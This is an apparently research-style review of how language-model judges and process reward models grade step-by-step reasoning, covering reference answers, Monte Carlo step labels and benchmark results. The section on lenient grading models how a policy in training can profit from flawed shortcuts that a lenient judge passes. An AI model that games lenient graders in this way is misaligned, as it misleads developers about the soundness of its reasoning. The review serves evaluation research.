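Studies of how models produce reasoning give mixed, indirect evidence. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured whether a model's reasoning clearly supported its answer and whether the answer depended on that reasoning. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that rewarding correct answers also encourages sound reasoning, and reports improvements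 on a measure that requires both the reasoning and the answer to be correct.

Two studies of unanswerable questions are more relevant to VAIR's missing-premise problems. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models for reasoning made them worse at declining to answer such questions. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found a similar effect for unanswerable mathematics problems, and the effect was smaller when 10% of the training data was unanswerable. This supports the idea that training can teach a model to produce an answer when it should object to the question. But both studies tested models on answering questions, not on grading someone else's reasoning.

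The training explanation is less straightforward for process reward models, because they learn to score individual steps and still miss many VAIR flaws. The VAIR paper suggests that the bias may enter through automatically generated step labels, which depend on whether later attempts reach the correct answer, but this is also a conjecture.

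## What changes when the judge is given a reference answer or solution?

References help judges tell right answers from wrong ones, and the improvement is sometimes large. Their effect on grades for individual steps is much less certain, because most experiments have asked for one verdict on the whole answer. Judges also don't always use a reference as intended. Some overrule it, and some move their own scores towards the score attached to it.

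The word "reference" covers three kinds of material:

| What the judge sees | What it helps the judge do | How it could distort step grades |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | Check the result without solving the problem | A match may excuse bad steps, and a mismatch may cast doubt on sound ones |
| Full model solution | Check intermediate results and notice missing steps | The judge may reject valid steps that the solution doesn't contain |
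| Marking scheme | Decide how much each part is worth | Points tied to one method may leave no credit for another |

In the problem about the 60-mile bicycle trip, with stops after 20 miles and 15 miles before the end, the flawed solution goes from 40 miles to the answer, 25, without showing the subtraction. A judge given only the correct answer can confirm the result, but that doesn't help it find the gap. A full solution might contain "60 − 20 = 40" and "40 − 15 = 25", which makes the missing subtraction easy to spot. A marking scheme might reserve a point for that subtraction, so the judge can also determine how many points to deduct for the omission.

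But a student could instead work out that the later stop is at mile 45 and then subtract 20. Both steps are valid, although 45 doesn't appear in the reference. A judge that only matches steps against the reference would reject the first step. If the scheme gives a point for "60 − 20 = 40", even a fair judge can't award that point for the student's first step.

### How references help

The best-known early result comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 compared two weaker models' answers to ten mathematics questions. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, which gave 20 verdicts per prompt. It accepted an incorrect answer as correct 14 times with the default prompt, 6 times when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and 3 times when it had a reference answer.

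GPT-4 had written that reference itself, so it contained nothing that GPT-4 couldn't work out. The benefit came from solving the problem without seeing anyone else's attempt. Zheng and colleagues found that the answers GPT-4 was grading could mislead it, even on an elementary problem it could solve. When it solved the problem in the same prompt as the two answers, it often repeated their mistake. This is the reverse of answer confirmation bias, because the solution being graded changes the judge's own answer.

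Twenty verdicts from a 2023 model are limited evidence. The test also counted only one kind of error, so a judge that had just become more likely to reject answers would also have scored better.

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) also uses the judge's own answer as the reference. Judges became much better at catching incorrect answers when this reference was right, but their performance fell when it was wrong, since a judge that trusts a wrong reference can penalise a correct answer.

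Reference quality can matter more than the strength of the judge. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, agreed better with human annotators when given high-quality references than GPT-4o did when given synthetic ones. This is the strongest practical argument for references, because a developer who can't afford a better judge, or whose problems are too hard for any available judge, can supply good answers instead.

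None of this shows how a reference affects the grading of individual steps. A judge could use the reference to classify every final answer correctly and still accept a bad step because the final answer matches.

### When the reference is wrong

Answer keys contain errors, so it matters whether a judge follows a wrong reference or overrules it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13 judges on factual questions. They replaced the true reference answer with a false one and wrote two candidate answers, one matching each reference. For example, they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with either another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or someone unconnected with football. The judge's task was to mark a candidate correct if it agreed with the reference provided.

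With a false reference, a judge that always followed it would score 100%, and one that ignored it in favour of the true answer would score 0%. A judge that rejected every candidate would score 50%. The effect was largest on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the false reference was a randomly chosen answer of the same type:

| Judge | Accuracy with true reference | Accuracy with false reference |
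|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |

The judges failed most often by rejecting candidates that matched the false reference. Llama's score is so low that it must also have accepted at least 27.6% of the candidates that contradicted the reference, presumably because it correctly judged them to be true.

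The judges' own beliefs seem to cause the loss of accuracy with false references. When Lee and colleagues chose a false reference that matched the judge's belief, the loss nearly disappeared. The judges could therefore do the task, but many stopped following the reference when it contradicted their beliefs. Plausible false references reduced accuracy less than random ones, and with a plausible one GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell only to 77.1%.

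Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are not reliably better at following the reference, and that standard prompt changes, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, do not fix the problem. But in their results, models trained to reason at length lost far fewer points than the others. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the other version, and GPT-5 lost almost none. The problem may therefore be much smaller in current judges than the average across the 13 models suggests.

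Whether a judge should follow the reference depends on the task. The judge should trust the reference if a policy or fact has changed since the judge was trained, but if the answer key has a mistake, overruling it protects a student who was right. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error, in which the judge ignored the reference and accepted an answer to the question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?". The error is borderline because the answer correctly addressed a more natural reading of the question than the one behind the reference.

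If a judge grading individual steps follows a wrong reference, every sound solution will appear to end in a wrong answer, and the judge has a reason to look for a faulty step that doesn't exist. Lee and colleagues graded only final answers, so their experiment didn't measure how often a judge would invent such a fault.

The results also make it harder to interpret tests of outcome bias that tell the judge a correct answer is wrong. A judge that rejects the false reference will look unbiased because its grades won't change.

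### When the reference comes with a score

Graders often receive a reference answer along with the mark it deserves. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether that mark affects the grade for a different answer. They gave five judges the same responses to general instructions and the same marking criteria, but changed the reference answer from one worth 1 out of 5 to one worth 2, 3, 4 or 5.

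Three of the judges, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, tended to give scores close to the reference's own score when the reference had scored between 1 and 4. A full-mark reference did not pull scores upwards in this way. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the responses a 5 when it had no reference, and it gave lower scores when it had a full-mark one. Agreement with human scores also tended to rise with the reference's score. For the two Qwen judges, only references that had scored 4 or 5 improved agreement.

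A judge can legitimately use a scored example to learn how strict the scale is. But it would then score better responses above the example and worse ones below it, and its scores would not cluster around the example's score.

The reference's score may not be the cause, because the text of the reference changed along with it. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write separate references to fit each of the lower scores. A judge given a poor sample answer may grade more leniently, or may be influenced by similarities between that answer and the one it is grading. Giving the same text different scores would separate the effect of the score from the effect of the text.

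Grades drift towards the reference's score, which shows that a reference can change a grade while the graded text stays the same. This drift isn't outcome bias, because the reference's score doesn't indicate whether the graded answer succeeded. The results support the usual practice of supplying a full-mark solution, at least for grades on whole answers.

### When a valid solution takes another route

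A reference solution usually shows one way to solve a problem. If the judge treats it as the only way, valid steps will lose marks for differing from it. This error is different from outcome bias, and it can affect a solution whose final answer is correct.

The most relevant data come from law. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini marked answers to German law exams using a reference solution and a ten-part marking scheme. Three human reviewers, who didn't know who or what had written the answers, also marked 45 of them. The judge's marks correlated well with the reviewers' average (r = 0.76) and had almost the same mean.

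According to Nagl and colleagues, the remaining disagreements were concentrated in presentation and in conclusions reached by reasoning that differed from the reference's. That fits the worry that the judge is too harsh on alternative routes, but disagreement alone doesn't show that it was.

Another of their analyses, however, is evidence against the simplest form of the bias, in which the judge rewards answers for resembling the reference. They measured how much each answer's wording overlapped with the reference and compared this with the gap between the judge's mark and the human one. If the judge were rewarding resemblance, its marks should have been higher relative to the human marks when the overlap was greater, but they were lower. With 45 answers, this is only suggestive. It also concerns words more than arguments, since an answer can make the same argument as the reference in different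 words or borrow its phrases for a different argument.

### Two benchmarks whose step judges see the solution

Recent benchmarks routinely use reference solutions to grade steps. How they convert the judge's verdicts into scores can penalise solutions that take a different route from the reference, even if the judge doesn't.

*Sci-ρ* is a set of science and mathematics problems with diagrams. Its creators, Azmi, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-ρ*, use GPT-5.4 to compare each model's steps with a reference solution. Precision is the share of the model's steps that the judge considers valid with respect to the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's steps that the model's solution covers. The step score combines them:

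$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the reference has five steps, and a model solves the problem by another method in four valid steps, covering two of the reference's five. If the judge accepts all four steps, precision is 1 and recall is 0.4, so the solution scores 0.57 even though it contains no mistakes. If the judge also rejects two of the steps that aren't in the reference, precision falls to 0.5 and the score to 0.44. The formula causes the drop from 1 to 0.57, and the judge's error causes the further drop to 0.44.

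Precision and recall were closely correlated (r = 0.959). Azmi and colleagues take this as a sign that both reflect the general quality of a model's reasoning. That is plausible, but unfamiliar methods could also lower both.

The step scores also broadly follow the accuracy of the final answers. GPT-5.4 answered 72.2% of the biology questions correctly and had a step score of 81.1, while a small model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, answered 16.1% correctly and had a step score of 28.6. We would expect this pattern if the judge graded the steps well, since better reasoning produces more correct answers, but also if it let the result influence its step grades. This judge was always given the correct answer.

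*MMReason*, a benchmark of difficult questions with images, handles unfamiliar steps more cautiously. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MMReason*, had GPT-4o split each response into steps and mark every step as correct, incorrect or unverifiable. They added the last category because some problems have several valid solutions, so a grader may be unable to decide about a step even with the reference. An unverifiable step gets 0.5. (The paper prints the scores for correct and incorrect steps as 0 and 1, which is presumably the wrong way round.)

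Because steps that GPT-4o couldn't verify get half credit, the judge doesn't have to guess whether they are correct. But a solution made up entirely of such steps would score 0.5 whether it was valid or not.

When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the questions themselves, it answered only 25.7% correctly, so it needed the help of a reference solution. A judge that can't solve a problem gains most from a reference solution, but it is also poorly equipped to recognise a valid alternative.

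### What a marking scheme adds

A marking scheme sets how much the final answer should count. Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026), in *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, graded solutions to statistics problems with 40% of the marks for the final answer, 35% for the step-by-step explanation and 25% for interpretation and reasoning. Under this scheme, a solution with a correct answer and worthless reasoning deserves 40%, so a judge that gives it 40% isn't showing outcome bias. The judge would be biased if the correct answer also led it to give higher marks for explanation and reasoning.

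Nagarkar and colleagues gave their judges a reference solution and the grading scheme the human graders used. On a scale from 0 to 5, the DeepSeek-based judge's marks differed from the human average by 1.06 points for the final answer, 0.88 for explanation and 0.79 for reasoning. Its marks were closer to the human marks than scores from text-similarity measures such as BERTScore. We can't tell from that comparison how much the reference or the scheme contributed, because that would require running the same judge without them.

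Another limitation is that a step in a reference solution may not contain any reasoning. In their published example, which is for a question about the thickness of cable sheaths, one "step" is an instruction to explain why the hypotheses are relevant to product quality. A judge can use it to check that the student covered the topic, but not to compare the student's argument with a reference argument.

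Separate marks for the result and the reasoning don't guarantee separate judgments. In *BenGER*, the judge's marks for applying the law to the facts correlated closely with its marks for reaching the right result. Some correlation is expected because good legal reasoning usually leads to the right result, but a judge that knew the result and let it influence its assessment of the reasoning would produce the same pattern. Answers with a correct result but flawed reasoning would best distinguish the two explanations, but they were rare.

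A judge can still be too lenient when it has both a reference and a marking scheme. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had both when it gave the inflated exam marks that Mao and colleagues describe. Marking schemes can also make a judge too harsh, as when ProofGrader double-counted mistakes.

### Does a reference make flaws look more obvious?

A judge that has read the full solution to the bicycle problem should find the missing subtraction more easily, because the solution contains information that helps it detect a flaw that was already there. The judge shows hindsight bias only if it then overestimates how easily someone without the solution would have noticed the flaw.

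Seeing a reference solution matters when the grade depends on how serious or careless a mistake is. If the reference makes an error look obvious, the judge may call a subtle slip a major one. The reference could also make the judge more lenient about a missing step, because a step the judge has just read may seem too obvious to need writing down.

None of the experiments above measures this. A test could start with flawed solutions that many judges have already graded without a reference, so that the researcher knows how often they caught each flaw. New judges would then estimate that rate, half of them with the reference solution and half without. The researcher would have to point out the flaw to both groups. Otherwise, the groups would differ in whether they knew about the flaw as well as in whether they had seen the reference.

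Suppose reference-free judges caught a flaw 40% of the time, and judges who were told about the flaw estimate that rate at 75% on average with the reference and 55% without it. Knowing about the flaw apparently made both groups overestimate how easy it was to find by at least 15 points. The reference added another 20 points, so H is 20 points for this test. To find out whether the added hindsight affects grades, the researcher could ask both groups how severely to mark the flaw.

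### The missing step-level experiment

The cleanest way to measure a reference's effect on step grades is to give a judge the same steps with and without it. Zheng and colleagues did keep the graded answers the same, but they recorded verdicts on whole answers. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* comes closer, with its search for faulty steps with and without the correct answer. Such comparisons seem to be rare, and a fuller experiment would also vary the kind of reference:

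| Reference shown | What it would test |
|---|---|
| None | How the judge grades without help |
| Correct final answer | Whether knowing the result changes the step grades |
| Full solution by the same method | Whether the judge finds more real flaws |
| Full solution by a different method | Whether valid but unfamiliar steps lose marks |
| Full solution and marking scheme | Whether assigning points changes the verdicts |
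| Solution to an unrelated problem | Whether a longer prompt alone affects the grades |

The solutions would need both valid and invalid steps, labeled by experts who had checked the unusual methods. Results should be reported separately for valid and invalid steps, because overall accuracy can hide a loss. For example, 100 steps might include 80 valid steps that follow the reference, 10 valid steps that follow another method, and 10 invalid steps. Without a reference, a judge might accept all 90 valid steps and catch 5 of the invalid ones, for 95% accuracy. With a reference, it might catch 9 of the invalid steps but reject 3 of the valid steps that follow another method. Accuracy would rise to 96%, but students using other methods would have 30% of their valid steps rejected, up from none.

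Adding a reference could also strengthen or weaken outcome bias itself. To measure that, the researcher would swap the final answer and calculate B, the measure of outcome bias introduced earlier, from the grades for the preceding steps. Doing this with and without the reference gives

$$\Delta B = B_{\text{with reference}} - B_{\text{without reference}}$$

A positive value means that the reference makes the judge more sensitive to the result. The prediction is clearest for problems the judge can't solve. Without a reference, the judge can't reliably identify the correct answer, so B should be small. A reference gives it that answer immediately. On problems the judge can solve, the reference could make little difference because the judge may be able to identify the correct answer without it.

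## How does the bias affect process supervision that relies on AI feedback?

Process supervision is meant to penalise bad reasoning even when it reaches the right answer. But a common automatic method labels each step by whether attempts continued from it reach the right answer, and reward models trained on these labels miss most flaws in solutions with correct answers. Labels written by a judge model work better on hard problems. If the judge is more lenient after a correct answer, though, it penalises bad reasoning least in the solutions where outcome feedback doesn't penalise it at all. Several training runs suggest that better step grades help, but none isolates the effect of this bias.

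### Monte Carlo step labels

Monte Carlo step labelling scores a step without anyone reading it. A developer cuts off a solution after step *t*, has a language model finish it *K* times, and counts how many of the finished solutions reach the known correct answer:

$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\left[a_k = a^*\right]$$

Here *a*ₖ is the final answer of the *k*th continuation, *a*\* is the correct answer, and the bracket equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

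In the problem about the 60-mile bicycle trip, the second stop is 15 miles before the end. Suppose a solution puts it 15 miles from the *start*. That step is invalid, and relying on it puts the stops 5 miles apart instead of 25. But a strong model may reread the problem and correct the mistake. If 6 of 8 continuations do this and reach 25, the invalid step scores 6/8, or 0.75.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight continuations per step and tried two kinds of label. A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, so the step above gets 0.75. A hard label is 1 if *any* of the eight reaches the correct answer, so the same step gets 1, as a perfect step would.

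Monte Carlo labels can also mark valid steps as wrong. On a difficult problem, a continuation from a valid step might have only a 20% chance of success. If eight continuations are sampled, all of them fail with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%, in which case the step gets a hard label of 0.

A stricter threshold doesn't solve this. When Zhang and colleagues required more of the eight continuations to succeed, the resulting reward models got worse. A repairable mistake on an easy problem can score 0.75 while a valid step on a hard problem scores 0.2, so a threshold high enough to reject the mistake would also reject the valid step.

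### Labels from judges and from people

Zhang and colleagues also had a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, check every step of 860,000 solutions.

Process supervision used human labels before it used AI feedback. Zhang and colleagues trace process reward models to Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023). Lightman's team recruited people to label reasoning steps and created a training set called PRM800K from their labels.

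How much results can influence human labels depends on what the labellers see. To build *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of 3,400 solutions, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to find the first wrong step. The annotators hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them the reference solutions and answers but told them to keep checking each step. Three annotators had to agree on every label. The researchers also discarded the solutions (under 1%) that had a wrong answer but in which annotators found no error, so the result helped determine which labels were kept.

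Labellers can also grade a step before there is any result. In *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), people supervised a model that answers questions with tools such as a search engine and a calculator. They marked each step as correct or incorrect, and rewrote it if necessary, before the model produced the next one. The researchers later rechecked the whole dataset with the answers available, so the final labels were not entirely independent of results.

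| Source of the step label | How the result can affect it |
|---|---|
| Sampled continuations (Monte Carlo) | The label is calculated from their final answers |
| A judge reading the whole solution | The judge sees the answer or works it out |
| People with a reference solution | They know whether the answer is correct |
| People grading each step before the next exists | They can only guess how the solution will end |

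### How often correct answers hide flawed steps

These differences matter only if flawed solutions often reach correct answers. In ProcessBench they do, especially on hard problems. The solutions came from twelve open models released in 2024, and the table shows how many of those with correct answers contained an error:

| Source of the problems | Correct-answer solutions with a flawed step |
|---|---|
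| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 51.8% |

On the hardest problems, a correct answer is weak evidence that every step is valid. Zheng and colleagues point out that this also makes Monte Carlo labels less reliable, because a continuation that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning still counts as a success.

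*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for a set of 500 MATH problems. Correct answers and valid reasoning almost always went together, which the paper attributes to how hard it is to reach a correct answer through invalid reasoning. The models differed from those in ProcessBench, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes on these problems. But the grader was also a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared each solution with a reference. Overlooking flaws in solutions with correct answers would have produced the same result.

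In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also used a language-model judge and still found many flaws. They sampled about 1,000 solutions by a small model, Qwen3-8B, to problems from a reinforcement learning dataset. The judge found at least one wrong step in half of the 388 solutions with correct answers. It marked 18.2% of the steps in those solutions as wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in wrong-answer solutions as correct. Feedback based only on the answer would have rewarded the steps marked wrong in the correct-answer solutions and penalised those marked correct in the others. The judge also approved every step of 18 solutions with wrong answers, so it probably missed some errors.

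### Training reward models on different labels

Zhang and colleagues trained process reward models on each kind of label and tested them in two ways. On ProcessBench, a model must find the first error in a solution or recognise that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones, so a model needs to do well on both to score highly. In the best-of-8 test, the reward model picks one of eight solutions to each problem and is scored only on whether that solution's final answer is correct.

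| Training labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (public Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo (new data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model (the same new data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on the same 860,000 solutions. The model trained on the judge's labels did better overall, but the one trained on Monte Carlo labels did better on grade-school problems (an F1 of 74.0 against 60.9). On Omni-MATH, the Monte Carlo model found the error in only 12.1% of flawed solutions and passed only 54.4% of sound ones, compared with 22.3% and 95.4% for the other model. So on hard problems the Monte Carlo model was too lenient and also rejected nearly half of the sound solutions, as we would expect if valid steps on those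 problems often get a label of 0.

Human labels gave the best results with the least data, but they covered different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low ProcessBench score for a model trained on automatically generated "pseudo labels", and concludes that real step annotations remain particularly important for finding errors.

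Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the Monte Carlo label and the judge's label matched on the location of the first error, which discarded about 60% of the data. The reward model trained on the rest scored far better on ProcessBench than the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels. They used the same filter to build the two models they released, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench.

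The filter works well when the two methods make different mistakes, but it can increase the share of wrong labels on flaws that both tend to miss. Suppose Monte Carlo labels pass 80% of some kind of flaw and the judge passes 50%, independently of each other. Out of 100 such flaws, both methods pass 40 and both catch 10, and the filter discards the 50 on which they disagree. Of the 50 that remain in the training data, 40 (80%) have the wrong label, compared with 50% if the developer had used the judge alone. Missing steps could be a flaw of this kind, because both a judge and a model that continues the solution can easily fill the gap.

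**Drift towards scoring outcomes.** The Monte Carlo model with the best result in the best-of-8 test was only third on ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-8 scores are inflated for reward models that tolerate bad reasoning, since a model gains nothing by rejecting a flawed solution that has the right answer. However, the four models' scores in that test differed little, and all were lower than the score from choosing the most common of the eight answers (66.2%).

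Zhang and colleagues found stronger signs of a shift towards outcomes in the scores themselves. Four publicly available reward models gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. They attribute this to developers' reliance on best-of-N tests.

The labels could also produce this pattern directly. Nothing follows the last step, so its Monte Carlo label depends only on whether the answer is correct. Earlier steps that contain mistakes get credit when the continuations repair them. A model trained on these labels would learn to give many wrong solutions their lowest score at the end, even if nobody had tuned it for best-of-N. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on Monte Carlo labels chose better solutions using only the last step's score, while models trained on human or judge labels did better using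 the combined scores of all the steps.

### Do reward models miss more flaws when the answer is right?

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* tested three process reward models on the VAIR solutions, which have correct answers and deliberately flawed steps. The best of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, had learned from filtered labels. A fourth judge, Jev, grades whole solutions and is not a process reward model, but the published ranges include it:

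| Solutions | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Range for all four judges |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed, wrong answer: rejected | 93.8% | 69.5–93.8% |
| Flawed, correct answer (VAIR): rejected | 67.8% | 41.6–67.8% |
| VAIR, circular reasoning only: rejected | 91% | 74–91% |
| VAIR, missing steps only: rejected | 49% | 18–49% |
| Sound, correct answer: passed | 79.3% | 79.3–89.8% |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected only 20.7% of sound solutions, so it could distinguish many solutions with missing steps from sound ones, although the paper describes the 49% figure as essentially chance. When it missed a flaw, its scores stayed above 0.8 to the end, as they did for sound solutions.

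The kind of flaw probably explains much of the drop from 93.8% to 67.8%, although the drop resembles the answer confirmation bias proposed for other judges. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reads from left to right and scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the final answer can't change the scores of earlier steps. On solutions with wrong answers, its lowest score so far typically fell below 0.5 before the halfway point, so an error in the working usually caused the low score, not the wrong answer at the end.

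ProcessBench allows a better comparison, because its flaws are ones that models made on their own. Zhang and colleagues report how often each reward model found the error in solutions with correct answers, and also how often it did so across all flawed solutions. Subtracting one from the other gives the rate for wrong answers. These are the results for the MATH problems, with 94 flawed solutions that have correct answers and 500 that have wrong ones:

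| Reward model | Labels | Error found, correct answer | Error found, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 12.8% | 19.0% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Monte Carlo | 13.8% | 23.2% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 18.1% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 9.6% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 50.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Filtered | 68.1% | 68.0% |
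| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Filtered | 76.6% | 73.8% |

All four models trained on Monte Carlo labels found fewer errors when the final answer was correct, while the other three did not. We would expect this if Monte Carlo labels teach a model to ignore mistakes that later steps can repair. However, one group had only 94 solutions, so each model's gap is imprecise. Errors that still lead to correct answers may also be harder to spot.

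The pattern is less clear on harder problems. The Monte Carlo models found fewer than 16% of the errors in either group, which leaves little room for a gap. On OlympiadBench, the share of errors that the other three found was 5 to 10 percentage points lower when the answer was correct, but there was hardly any difference on Omni-MATH.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B drops 26 points on VAIR but shows no comparable drop on the natural errors in MATH problems. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* offers two possible reasons for the model's failures on VAIR. The model may give too little weight to earlier steps, so that it accepts a true statement that doesn't follow from anything, or training on Monte Carlo labels may have led it to accept gaps that a strong model can fill. A simpler possibility is that its training data contained few such flaws, since models rarely delete or shuffle the steps of their own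 solutions. The paper tests none of these explanations.

### What lenient grades do to training

A judge that is more lenient after a correct answer can weaken the training penalty for bad reasoning. As an invented example, suppose a judge passes 95% of sound steps whatever the answer, but passes 5% of flawed steps when the answer is wrong and 40% when it is right. If a pass is worth one point, a flawed step earns on average 0.90 points less than a sound one when the answer is wrong, but only 0.55 less when it is right. Outcome feedback already penalises solutions with wrong answers. For solutions with right answers, the step grade is the only penalty for bad reasoning, and it is 39% smaller.

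Whether this changes what the model learns depends on its alternatives. Suppose it can solve hard problems in two ways. A careful attempt gives a sound solution with the right answer 60% of the time, and otherwise makes an error and gets the wrong answer. A shortcut, such as guessing the answer from a pattern, is always flawed but gets the right answer 80% of the time. The model earns one point for a right answer and one if the judge passes the key step:

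| Feedback | Careful attempt | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Answer plus a judge that passes 5% of all flawed steps | 1.19 | 0.85 |
| Answer plus the lenient judge | 1.19 | 1.13 |

Feedback on the answer alone favours the shortcut. Adding the consistent judge puts the careful attempt well ahead, but adding the lenient judge puts it only barely ahead. The shortcut would win again if the judge passed more than 47.5% of flawed steps when the answer was right. GPT-5 gave full marks to 48.4% of the VAIR solutions, just above that threshold, although its rate for natural shortcuts could be quite different.

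The lenient judge is still better than no judge. Among solutions with right answers, it passes sound steps more than twice as often as flawed ones, so its grades push the model in the right direction, but less strongly. The result depends heavily on how developers weight the two kinds of feedback. If the step grade counted twice as much in this example, the careful attempt would score higher, 1.78 to 1.46.

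An average pass rate of 40% can also hide a worse problem. If the judge passes 10% of one kind of flaw and 70% of another, a model in training can learn to make the second kind, for which the penalty is 0.25 points instead of 0.55. For some judges, detection rates on VAIR vary this much between kinds of flaw.

A judge may be lenient on solutions with correct answers because it sees the answer or because the flaws in those solutions are subtler. The effect on training is the same either way, but hiding the answer would help only in the first case.

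### Is a good step a valid one or a useful one?

Some step labels use results deliberately. On one view, a good step is one that raises the chance of success, so a Monte Carlo label measures step quality and isn't biased for using results. A single result depends on luck, but averaging over eight fresh continuations removes much of that luck. A repairable mistake scores 0.75 because it leaves a 75% chance of success, at least for the model that continues the solution.

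This view also explains what is wrong with a valid but useless step. A solution that restates the problem five times contains no invalid step but makes no progress. A label based on the *change* in the chance of success would score those restatements zero. It would also penalise the mistake in the bicycle problem if the chance of success had been higher before it. For example, if all eight continuations from the previous step had succeeded, the mistake would score 0.75 − 1 = −0.25.

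For many tasks, usefulness may be the only sensible standard for judging a step, because an action such as a web search is neither valid nor invalid. Nath and colleagues therefore told their annotators to mark a step as correct if it was a reasonable action towards the final answer, even though they had not yet seen how the attempt would end.

Zhang and colleagues take the opposing view that a step must be valid in itself. They distinguish process reward models, which should assess whether the current step is correct, from value models, which predict whether the solution will succeed. In their view, Monte Carlo labelling trains process reward models on data suited to value models.

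The best argument for their position is that a step's Monte Carlo label depends on which model continues the solution, but its validity doesn't. A weak model might correct the bicycle mistake in 1 of 8 continuations and a stronger one in all 8, which would raise the soft label of the same false statement from 0.125 to 1. Monte Carlo labels could therefore become less useful for identifying invalid steps as models improve.

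The choice of label depends on what the developer wants it for. Labels that forecast success are useful for finding more correct answers, and they show which steps helped, which a single grade for the whole solution cannot. But they don't catch bad reasoning behind correct answers, because a flawed step still scores well whenever the model can work around the flaw. Developers who want reasoning that people can check, or that will hold up on problems with no known answer, need labels for whether each step is valid.

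A judge should not raise its grade for a step because this particular solution ended well, whether the grade is meant to measure the step's validity or its chance of leading to success. The ending has no bearing on whether the step is valid, and one ending is a poor estimate of the chance of success.

### Evidence from training runs

Xie and colleagues come closest to testing how step grades affect what a model learns. They gave a judge a checklist for each problem, with items for good practice, known mistakes and exceptional insights. In an earlier method, Rubrics as Rewards, the judge's verdicts add up to one score for the whole response. In the new method, the judge assigns each item to a step, and only that step gets the reward or penalty. Both methods also reward correct answers.

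| Training method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (final answer only) | 58.54 | 61.65 |
| GRPO-VPS (adds rewards for steps that make the correct answer likelier) | 61.68 | 61.40 |
| DAPO (final answer only, improved method) | 67.26 | 72.31 |
| Rubrics as Rewards (one checklist score) | 68.96 | 73.06 |
| Step-wise rubric rewards | 72.53 | 75.81 |

The figures are average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Step-wise rubric rewards did best at both model sizes. The fairest comparison without step grades is DAPO, whose settings Xie and colleagues reused. GRPO-VPS, which applies the first view of a good step, improved on GRPO for the smaller model but not the larger. These results are weak evidence against that view, because the checklists also brought in knowledge from a stronger model, GPT-5.

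The evidence on the reasoning itself is much more limited. Another language-model judge checked one solution to each of 30 competition problems. With step-wise rewards, 14 of the 30 solutions had a correct answer, and the judge found no wrong steps in those 14. With Rubrics as Rewards, 12 of 29 had a correct answer, and the judge found a wrong step in 2 of those 12. Two flawed solutions are too few to support a conclusion, and a judge influenced by correct answers would probably miss others.

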